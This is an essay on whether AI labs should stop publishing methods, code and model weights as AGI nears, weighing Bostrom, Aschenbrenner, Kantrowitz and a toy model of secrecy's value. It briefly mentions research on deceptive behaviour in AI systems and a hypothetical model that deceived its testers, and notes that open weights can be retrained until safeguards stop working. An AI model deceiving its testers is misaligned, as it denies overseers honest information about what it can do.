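# Whether the case for scientific openness weakens as AI nears transformative capability

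## What openness means in AI research and why nearness might matter

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) research means releasing methods, code, data sets or trained models so that other people can use them. As the field developed, university and company researchers presented at the same conferences and built on each other's results, and most of them assumed that this served science better than secrecy would. Openness might be the right policy for decades and still be wrong for the last few years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility early, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). It became a prominent policy position in 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay calling on the leading American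 labs to lock down their research.

### The dimensions of openness

Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. His list covers openness about scientific ideas, source code, data and safety techniques, and about a project's capabilities, expectations, goals, plans and governance. Any current list also has to include model weights, which his does not. Weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Training sets them at great expense, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

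A lab can be open in some ways and closed in others. Google published the architecture behind today's language models in 2017, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it disclosed none of the basic facts the index looked for about Gemini 2.5. Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, let anyone download their models' weights but revealed little about the training data beyond its size. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train and run its model. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it had a model capable of gold-medal performance at the world's leading mathematics competition, but held the model back for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Meta has talked openly about its plans for "superintelligence", AI far beyond the best humans, but has suggested that it may keep those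 models behind a paywall, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

Companies that release their model weights tend to disclose less about safety than those that don't. Wan and colleagues checked which of 100 possible disclosures each company had made about its flagship model at the time. The figures below are the share of disclosures each company made in each group.

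| | DeepSeek (R1) | Meta (Llama 4) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | IBM (Granite 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Risks | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the split still shows that whether Anthropic is more open than DeepSeek depends on which dimension of openness is meant.

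Strictly, the index measures transparency, meaning disclosure that lets outsiders judge what a lab is doing, whether or not it lets them copy the work. Transparency and the release of model weights often don't go together. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but they averaged 30 points out of 100, below the average of about 41 for all companies. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and does not release its flagship's weights, finished among the top three and disclosed everything the researchers asked about its use of computing power. The difference matters to the debate over closure because a reason to stop rivals from copying a lab's methods is not automatically a reason to stop an auditor from checking its safety claims. Bostrom similarly argued that public preparation for advanced AI requires knowledge of labs' capabilities and plans but not access to their code.

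Loose use of "open source" blurs this further. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel prefer "open-weight" for models that people can download and modify but cannot rebuild because the developer has withheld the data or the training code. Such models now make up much of the ecosystem. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

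### What changes near the end

A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, mainly has to protect the weights of its best model and its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. A rival that obtains the weights can run that model, but one that learns the methods and has enough computing power can train its own models and improve on them.

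Both become more valuable if AI research is automated, meaning that AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI. In 2025, AI Frontiers listed some early examples: generating training data, designing the models that score another model's answers during training, and making training more efficient. If each generation of AI helps to build a more capable one, progress could speed up sharply. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months (the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability) might mean a much larger gap in capability than it does when progress is slower.

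None of this weakens the ordinary case for openness, which Bostrom made before discussing the long run. Ideas are non-rival goods, meaning that one lab can use an algorithm without stopping others from using it, so publication spreads the benefit at almost no cost. Groups that read each other's work duplicate less effort. Outsiders also catch mistakes that insiders miss. Bostrom suspected that this helps safety work most, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe. Researchers also like to publish because papers build their reputations, so a lab that allows it can hire better people.

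Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have objected to part of the case for openness, because a firm that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to pay for new ones. Bostrom concluded that requiring everyone to be more open could speed or slow progress, depending on context, but that a single lab voluntarily opening its basic research would probably speed it up. The presumption therefore favoured publishing, even though the benefit was not guaranteed.

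Timing matters because developers are racing each other. If every lab has the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data, and the race gets closer. Bostrom worried about how a close race would affect the final stage of development. Suppose the last piece of work needed to control an advanced system takes six months and can begin only once the system is otherwise complete. A developer with a long lead can stop to do that work, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind can stop only by giving up first place, perhaps to someone less careful.

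That disadvantage depends heavily on when the research is published. If rivals would rediscover a method within two years, publishing it ten years before AGI doesn't change who has it when AGI arrives, but publishing it six months before AGI gives rivals something they would otherwise have lacked in the decisive period. This is why Bostrom suggests that "the optimum strategy may depend on time." A project might collect the benefits of openness early and close later.

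He saw a problem with planning to switch from open to closed. Openness is attractive partly because it reassures others that no single group will monopolise advanced AI, and a policy that its owner can reverse at the critical moment does not provide that reassurance. Starting open may also give up an option, if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse. These are real drawbacks, but they weaken the case for switching more than they weaken the claim that publishing late has greater drawbacks than publishing early. That claim seems sound as far as it goes, but its importance depends on how the race actually unfolds and how much scrutiny is lost to secrecy.

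### What the labs publish and withhold

The leading labs are already much less open than when they began. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). A year later, Bostrom wrote that most leading developers worked with a high degree of openness, and that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences.

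Publication counts since then show a mixed picture. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, reports that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. The remaining industry papers are better documented, possibly because companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. Yet *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that the number of AI preprints written only by industry authors roughly doubled in 2024 and grew by another 20% in 2025. Both findings can be true, because academic output grew even faster and "industry" includes far more than the few frontier labs.

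A study led by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis searched for papers from all 317 AI companies that had ever reached a private valuation above $1 billion, counting only those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on the study (许, 2026). OpenAI drew nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work, and the sample of start-ups excludes Google and Meta. The study is therefore better evidence of a retreat from scientific journals and conferences than of secrecy. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, offered a commercial explanation: drug companies can publish because patents protect them,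 whereas AI companies gain little by disclosing a technical advance.

AI companies disclose least about the things that would help their competitors most. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each made at most three of the 34 disclosures that Wan and colleagues sought about data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Companies were much more open about permitted uses, and they commonly published evaluations of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail to repeat the tests. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the scoring criteria changed between those years. The drop therefore overstates the change by an unknown amount, but some of it is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

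Commercial secrecy also affects the people whose job is to check the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cited trade secrets in seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in October in Stan's (2026) *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. In November, Google DeepMind researchers under confidentiality agreements asked for the freedom to discuss AI risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

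Labs also keep some models entirely to themselves. They have always tested models internally before release, which is sensible. In 2025, AI Frontiers identified a second motive: a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product that competitors can buy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen sources, reported that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, meaning use inside the lab that built them, and many employees doubted that the strongest models could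 be released safely. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Some AI models are available to selected partners but not to the public. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a handful of organisations through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak. In July 2026 the US government began to dictate who gets such access, according to two people cited in the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

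### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models are the main exception to this drift. They have generally trailed the best closed models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and the gap has since narrowed. Some closed labs also release weights, but not for their best models. OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. AI Frontiers described this as an unspoken consensus among companies to release weights only for models behind the frontier, and objected that it would leave everyone else renting essential technology from a few firms.

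In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. The technical point is hard to dispute, because people can copy the weights indefinitely, and Özcan and colleagues explain that they can also retrain the model cheaply until its safeguards stop working, sometimes by accident. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that the scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, feared that research would suffer if scientists lost access to Chinese open-weight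 models, which they can study and modify in ways that closed models do not allow.

Part of the dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. US officials accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models cheaply. Defenders of open weights feared that a crackdown would also restrict independently developed models.

An industry letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued for releasing model weights publicly. Its signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 to sign, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent, Constantin noted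 that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). A later list includes OpenAI and Google but still not Anthropic. However, Anthropic also opposes blanket bans on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), so the two sides are closer than the list of signatories suggests.

American policy currently leans towards release. In August the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier systems, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption covers open-weight models from US companies, and officials had no plans to publish the review framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. If Amodei is right about recall,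 the plan is awkward because the government would review models that a company can still withdraw but exempt those that nobody can.

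## The argument for closing the labs as AGI approaches

### From takeoff speed to a schedule

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they presented openness as a safety measure. Sam Altman, its co-chair, told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that many people with many AI systems would keep the occasional malicious user in check. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that someone who built a superintelligence carelessly was a likelier danger than someone who used one maliciously. Anyone who could reliably direct a superintelligence, he reasoned, would already have solved the hardest problem, which is keeping it under control at all.

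Alexander pictured a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins if they start even, so Dr. Good needs a head start. Alexander had hoped he would get one because the best researchers would join the careful side. If everyone publishes everything, Dr. Good loses that lead and the most careless developer sets the pace. Dr. Good may work out the principles and hold off building anything dangerous, but Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on.

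Alexander objected to openness only in some possible futures. If AI improves gradually and people can control it easily, many groups will have roughly equal systems, and openness helps with the main worry, which is that one owner might monopolise the technology. In a "hard takeoff", though, an AI as clever as a cow on January 1 might be proving the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. Giving everyone a copy would achieve little, because so little time separates the first useful AI from the point where nobody controls it. Alexander also considered fast progress with obedient AI, where Altman's malicious user really would be dangerous, which is a reason not to give him the research. Alexander judged the protection against monopoly too small a benefit to justify a risk of extinction.

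His objection applied from the day OpenAI opened, so he did not advise it to publish at first and stop later. He assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that anyone could run once they leaked. He has since dropped that assumption. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he says he is neutral on open weights and explains that the early critics did not yet know how much computing power and training would matter. People who download a model today can use it, but most cannot build a better one.

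The idea of a schedule came from inside OpenAI. On January 2, 2016, Elon Musk, the other chair, received an email linking to Alexander's essay and warning that open-sourcing AI might be very dangerous. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same morning. He fairly restated the worry that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still right in the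 short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk.

The email illustrates Bostrom's problem with planned switches. Altman had told Levy that everything would be available to everyone. A few weeks earlier he had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. People who supported OpenAI because of the public promise were relying on a policy that its leaders already expected to reverse. The plan was not a closely kept secret, however. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a reply to *Wired* conceding that giving away research might not be the best approach in the longer term.

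OpenAI was publishing most of its research in 2018, but it wrote in its Charter that year that it expects "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. It also expects sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter gives no criterion for when OpenAI should start publishing less. It is more specific about how OpenAI would respond to a close race. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful project that is close to reaching AGI and to help it instead, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

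OpenAI did close, but not because it had reached the point the schedule described. When it withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, Sutskever said of its earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong" (interview with The Verge, reproduced on downes.ca). A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked him whether safety or money had driven the decision. He answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason and that the field was in a "competitive phase", though he expected safety to become the obvious reason one day. A lab's silence is therefore poor evidence that its leaders think AGI is near, since they would also withhold details for commercial reasons.

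The later record is even less consistent. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever went on to found, planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence with no products along the way, but Marketing AI Institute reported that in November 2025 he said any plan would have to include gradual release. That concerns access to the finished AI, not to the methods behind it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to put general AI in as many hands as possible but does not commit to publishing research. He also calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, "misplaced". By its own account, then, OpenAI has already misjudged once how close it was to the dangerous stage.

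### "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner's main concern was theft. In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, he noted that the leading labs had already stopped publishing their main advances. But he complained in the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" that they guarded these advances no better than an ordinary start-up would, so the Chinese government could steal them. His argument also supports not publishing, because guarding a method would do little good if the lab's own staff presented it at conferences.

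He wanted to protect two things, the first of which was model weights. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have done China little good, because the model was not very powerful and its weights do not show how to build the next one. But if the weights were those of an AGI, a rival could obtain the product of trillions of dollars of investment by copying one file. Securing them against a determined state would take years of preparation and, in his view, government help.

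The second was algorithmic secrets, which he wanted guarded at once. He expected AGI around 2027, and the methods for training it had to be invented first. Labs were running short of internet text to train on, so they were looking for ways around this "data wall", such as having models learn from trial and error or from data that other models generate. Whatever worked would go into every later training run, so the right method, if stolen, would still be useful in 2027, when weights stolen in 2024 would be outdated. He predicted that without better security the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months.

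He estimated the value of the secrets from the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given result, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to a computing cluster ten times larger, and a four-year lead to one a hundred times larger. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, hence his figure of 10 to 100 times more compute. American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs by perhaps a factor of three, so a single year of leaked methods could cancel that effect.

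The figure depends almost entirely on how long the lead would otherwise last. If a rival would find the same methods independently six months later, the secrets are worth a factor of about 1.8 on the same trend. Aschenbrenner had reason to think even his own range too low, because a rival without the successor to current training methods might be stuck at the data wall however many chips it bought. That is possible, but only if the successor is hard to rediscover as well as valuable.

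Aschenbrenner most feared a later theft, in which China steals the weights of a model that can do the work of an AI researcher, just before the lab that built it uses it to speed up its own research. China would gain the ability to automate AI research, rather than just a product. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of the essay, he estimated that a leading lab could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. A thief would need a great many chips to do the same, but he thought China could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States. This scenario also brings back the assumption that Alexander has abandoned, because anyone with enough chips and a copy of an automated researcher can improve on what they have taken.

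Such a theft would also cause the close race that Bostrom feared. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could pause for safety work with a lead of one or two years but not one or two months, and that China might skip the precautions too. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he calls such a pause "cashing in" part of the lead. The lead plays the same role between countries as Dr. Good's head start does between the two doctors.

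An obvious objection to strict security is that it slows research. Vetting staff, isolating computers and dividing teams all take time, and a single lab that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to competitors that don't. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. He argued that if every American lab accepted the same slowdown, none would fall behind another, and the country would be better off keeping its advances at 90% of full speed than moving at full speed while rivals stole everything. He added that the government would eventually impose a crackdown anyway, and that tightening security gradually would hurt less than doing it all at once just before superintelligence.

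This reply compares perfect secrecy with total leakage, and real cases fall between the two. Suppose that rivals obtain a share *a* of a lab's advances under loose security and a smaller share *b* under strict security, which slows the lab to 90% of its normal pace. The lab then keeps 0.9 × (1 − *b*) of a normal year's advances to itself with strict security, and 1 − *a* without it. If strict security works perfectly, it is worth having when rivals would otherwise obtain more than 10% of the work. If rivals still obtain half the work under strict security, it is worth having only when they would otherwise obtain more than 55%. Aschenbrenner thought nearly everything was leaking, so on his view strict security is well worth having. But his 10% covers only the friction of security, and a lab that also gives up ideas and corrections from outside will slow down more.

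### The six premises

Aschenbrenner did not set out his case as a reply to the defenders of open science. Turning it into one takes six premises:

1. The benefits of openness come slowly.
2. Little time remains before AGI.
3. The outcome is decisive: whoever is ahead at the end gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
4. Automated AI research replaces the outside researchers whose help a closed lab gives up.
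5. A lab can keep its secrets from serious rivals at a tolerable cost.
6. The leader will use its lead well, above all to make its AI safe.

If all six premises hold, frontier labs should stop releasing work that would help rivals catch up, and start guarding it, before AGI arrives. The first two premises imply that most of the benefits of openness would come too late to matter. The third implies that losing the lead would do much more harm than losing some progress. If the fifth is false, a lab bears the drawbacks of secrecy and loses its secrets anyway. If the sixth is false, the lead may benefit only the lab that holds it.

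Aschenbrenner argued for the second, third and fifth. On the second, he expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, even if humans remained a bottleneck for a few years. On the third, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thought even a lead of months might be decisive if progress were fast enough. On the fifth, he estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He also pointed to trading firms that keep their methods secret although an employee could give them away in an hour, and to the physicists who withheld fission results in 1940.

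The first premise does not appear in Aschenbrenner's essay. He comes closest when he calls academia "surprisingly irrelevant" to frontier progress, which would make the benefits of openness small rather than slow, and would support the argument equally well. But he also observes that labs used to publish almost everything, and that this is why so many companies and open-source projects had good models in 2024. Published work evidently spread fast, so the argument succeeds only if copying is much quicker than contributing back. Aschenbrenner does not show this, though it is plausible, since a rival can adopt a published method as soon as it reads the paper, while the lab that published it must wait for somebody to improve the method and publish in turn.

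He states only part of the fourth premise. He argues at length that AI will automate AI research, but he uses this to show that progress will accelerate and doesn't conclude that outsiders will become dispensable. The timing is also a problem, because he wanted algorithmic secrets locked down in 2024, several years before he expected automated researchers to exist. A lab that followed his advice would give up outside help for those years with nothing to replace it. The fourth premise can justify closure at the very end, but the earlier closure he called for has to rest on the claim that outsiders already add little.

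His evidence for that claim comes from an exchange with a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to frontier progress if more research effort speeds it up so much. Bradbury's answer was that academics lack computing power, which suggests that millions of automated researchers would also run short of it. Aschenbrenner replied that strong academics probably number only in the thousands, that most had been working on the wrong problems, and that automated researchers would be far faster and more careful. He also said that academics don't know what the labs know, so they choose irrelevant questions and test their ideas against badly tuned baselines. If so, secrecy partly explains why outsiders contribute so little, and their record under secrecy cannot show what they would add if the labs were open.

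The sixth premise is closer to a hope, because Aschenbrenner shows that a long lead would allow a developer to slow down for safety, but not that it would. He reports that whenever the labs face hard choices about security, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail over the national interest". A company that won't make a modest sacrifice to protect its lead may not give up six months of that lead for safety. He expected the government to take charge before then, in which case the premise depends on whether a government racing against China would be more patient. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for his optimism about safety. If the safety problem is harder than he expected, a developer would have to give up more of its lead to solve it.

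### How much openness the argument rules out

In this argument, openness does harm only when a rival uses what a lab releases to catch up sooner. The argument therefore applies to training methods, code and the weights of the best models. It applies much less to old weights, since Aschenbrenner himself thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little. Other objections to releasing weights, such as misuse by criminals, don't depend on a race and need their own defence.

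If a lab instead reports that its newest model deceived its testers, or that it can break into well-defended computer systems, rivals learn very little that they can copy, but governments and other researchers learn a good deal about what is coming. Careless rivals may even be a reason to publish safety techniques, since in Alexander's race everyone is better off if Dr. Amoral adopts Dr. Good's safety methods. The OpenAI Charter made this distinction in 2018, when it predicted less publishing in general but more sharing of safety research.

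The line is sometimes hard to apply. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, and a detailed account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how the lab trained it. Even from an announcement of a new capability, rivals learn that it is achievable, and they might then fund an approach they had dismissed. The six premises do not establish that these hints add up, or that nobody can reliably separate them from the harmless parts. Defenders of closure could add that claim as a seventh premise, but they would have to show that the hints speed up rivals enough to outweigh the benefit of what the public learns.

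A lab that hid everything would also make it impossible to check the sixth premise, that the leader can be trusted to use its lead to work on safety. Outsiders can judge this only if they know roughly how capable its systems are, what has gone wrong with them and how much effort is going into fixing it. Keeping the lab's methods secret is consistent with the case for closure, provided the lab still shares this information.

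### Early criticism of the timeline

The second premise drew the most criticism at first. Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that AGI by 2027 depended on several unproven assumptions. He held that language models matched patterns without reasoning. At the time, the best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%, and GPT-4 could not reliably multiply long numbers. High-quality public training data might run out by about 2028. Models also invented facts, and an AI research assistant that built on its own inventions would soon be useless. AI researchers who answered a survey did not expect a 50% chance of automating work like their own until 2060.

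Much of this criticism now looks weak. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician has used a language model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it hard to maintain that such models cannot reason. The criticism of acting on a mistaken deadline has held up better because it doesn't depend on what models could do in 2024. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe a contest is existential and nearly over can rationalise almost anything. He mentioned nationalising the labs, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models, and feared that such steps would stifle the collaboration needed to make AI safe. If AGI were ten years further off, the world would have ten more years for safety research and diplomacy, and a good part of that would have been lost by closing early. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the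 same thesis.

Kannegieter wrote that if the labs had secret results showing that AGI was near, they should publish them so that others could examine and reproduce them. The second premise is a claim about the frontier, and the people with the best evidence for it work at the companies that could stop publishing if it were accepted. Outsiders who are asked to accept closure because time is short therefore have to take that claim largely on trust, unless labs keep disclosing what their models can do.

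Aschenbrenner's other forecasts have a mixed record. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls have run counter to the security response he expected. He also predicted that proprietary models would pull far ahead of open ones once labs stopped publishing. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* objects that the gap seemed to be closing, citing an Epoch AI estimate that open models were about a year behind. In 2026 Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post put the gap at about six months and said it had stayed there for several years.

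At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner assumes, a gap of six months to a year equals a factor of two or three in computing power, well short of 10 to 100. The comparison is rough, because the gap reflects chips and money as well as methods, and it leaves out models that the labs have not released. A small gap also doesn't refute him outright. He predicted a wide one only if the labs kept their secrets, so he could say that the secrets leaked. But the followers may equally have found the same methods themselves, in which case tighter security would have helped the leaders very little.

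## How the length of a contest changes the value of secrecy

The first premise of the case for closure is that the benefits of openness come slowly. That is a reason for secrecy only if little time is left in the contest. But secrecy also achieves less in a short contest, because a rival cut off from new results takes time to fall behind.

### Kantrowitz on long and short secrecy

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy can help a country briefly but weakens it over time. He knew military research firsthand, having founded a laboratory that worked on missile nose cones and high-powered lasers. His title comes from Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz accepted that publishing helps an adversary, but he argued that in a long peacetime rivalry the open society gains more from publishing than the adversary does.

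He used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions, which is closer to transparency than to the release of methods. But his argument about technical progress requires outsiders to see much of the technical work.

Kantrowitz borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances by trying out conjectures and eliminating errors, and he thought secrecy obstructed both. People at the top of a hierarchy rarely listen to a really new idea until it has won support elsewhere, and an inventor in a secret project has almost nowhere else to find that support. Most errors are easy to correct because nobody important minds. Others are "cherished", meaning that powerful people have staked their prestige, careers or budgets on them. In open science, critics attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the same dispute becomes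 a political fight in technical language, and the stronger faction wins. Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for large advances, because managers can plan a small improvement but nobody can plan an invention. Building AGI is about as large an advance as anyone has attempted.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts, and that the corruption spreads. In his view, officials who see a colleague go unpunished for using classification to hide a failure or outmanoeuvre another agency do the same. In 1982 President Reagan issued an order forbidding officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes. Kantrowitz thought these prohibitions fairly described how people use secrecy.

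Because this spread takes time, he allowed that "for a short time, secrecy may be an effective tactic." The United States created new scientific organisations at the start of the Second World War and staffed them with people used to open science, who might not tolerate the abuse of secrecy. He believed the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with a mature system of secrecy.

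A defender of closure can use this exception. Many researchers at the frontier labs came from universities or from companies that published freely, so a lab that closes for the last few years before AGI might benefit from secrecy before its researchers lose the habits they formed there.

Kantrowitz offered little evidence that secret programmes get worse with age. His most developed example is cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected to open research by mathematicians who knew none of the agency's secrets, because their papers might reveal to other countries that those countries' codes were weak. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected large secret programmes abroad to miss things that a handful of people working in the open would find. An American secret programme could presumably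 miss them too. He therefore wanted small public research programmes, kept separate from the classified ones, to give early warning. This argument shows that secret programmes miss things, but leaves open whether they miss more as they age. In *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a profile in Reason, Kantrowitz said he still needed to learn the history of secrecy to make his case better.

Some of that history fits his argument poorly. The NSA, the big defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA have all done secret technical work for decades, and they were not obviously much worse at it in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because budgets grew over the same period and may have masked a decline, and an agency that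 can classify its failures will look better than it is. Still, anyone who claims that the damage from secrecy accumulates has to show it. A general impression that secretive organisations are wasteful isn't enough, because they might have been equally wasteful in their first year.

Private companies are another difficulty for Kantrowitz's argument, since they routinely develop products in secret and many do well. He could reply that customers eventually expose a firm's cherished errors by refusing to buy its products. That reply works for a model sold to the public, but much less well for one a lab uses only for its own research.

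### An illustrative model

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters whether the damage accumulates. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real values for AI labs.

Suppose that a leader and a rival both publish, and both make one year's progress per year. The lead stays constant. Then the leader closes. Its speed drops to 0.9 of full speed, which matches Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown from strict security. It then loses a further 0.1 of full speed each year as cherished errors and bad habits build up. The rival can no longer use the leader's results and moves at 0.6. After *t* years the leader is therefore moving at 0.9 − 0.1*t* and pulling away at 0.3 − 0.1*t*. Summed over *T* years of secrecy, this gives:

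lead gained = 0.3*T* − 0.05*T*²

The gain, measured in years of progress at full speed, peaks at 0.45 (a little over five months) after three years and falls to zero after six. The table gives the gain in months and adds two variations. In one, the leader stays at 0.9 of full speed indefinitely. In the other, the leader slows as before, but the rival stays at 0.85 of full speed.

| Years of secrecy | Growing cost, rival at 0.6 | Constant cost, rival at 0.6 | Growing cost, rival at 0.85 |
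|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 10.8 | −3.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 21.6 | −18.0 |

If the yearly loss from secrecy is constant, each year of secrecy adds the same 0.3, so the leader gains more from it in a long contest than in a short one. The leader should then have stopped publishing long ago, and the approach of AGI gives no new reason to stop. The argument that openness is right for decades but wrong at the end therefore requires either that the losses grow or, as a separate premise, that a lead is worth more at the end. With growing losses, the best plan for a ten-year contest is to publish for seven years and stop for the last three, which is roughly the policy in Sutskever's 2016 email.

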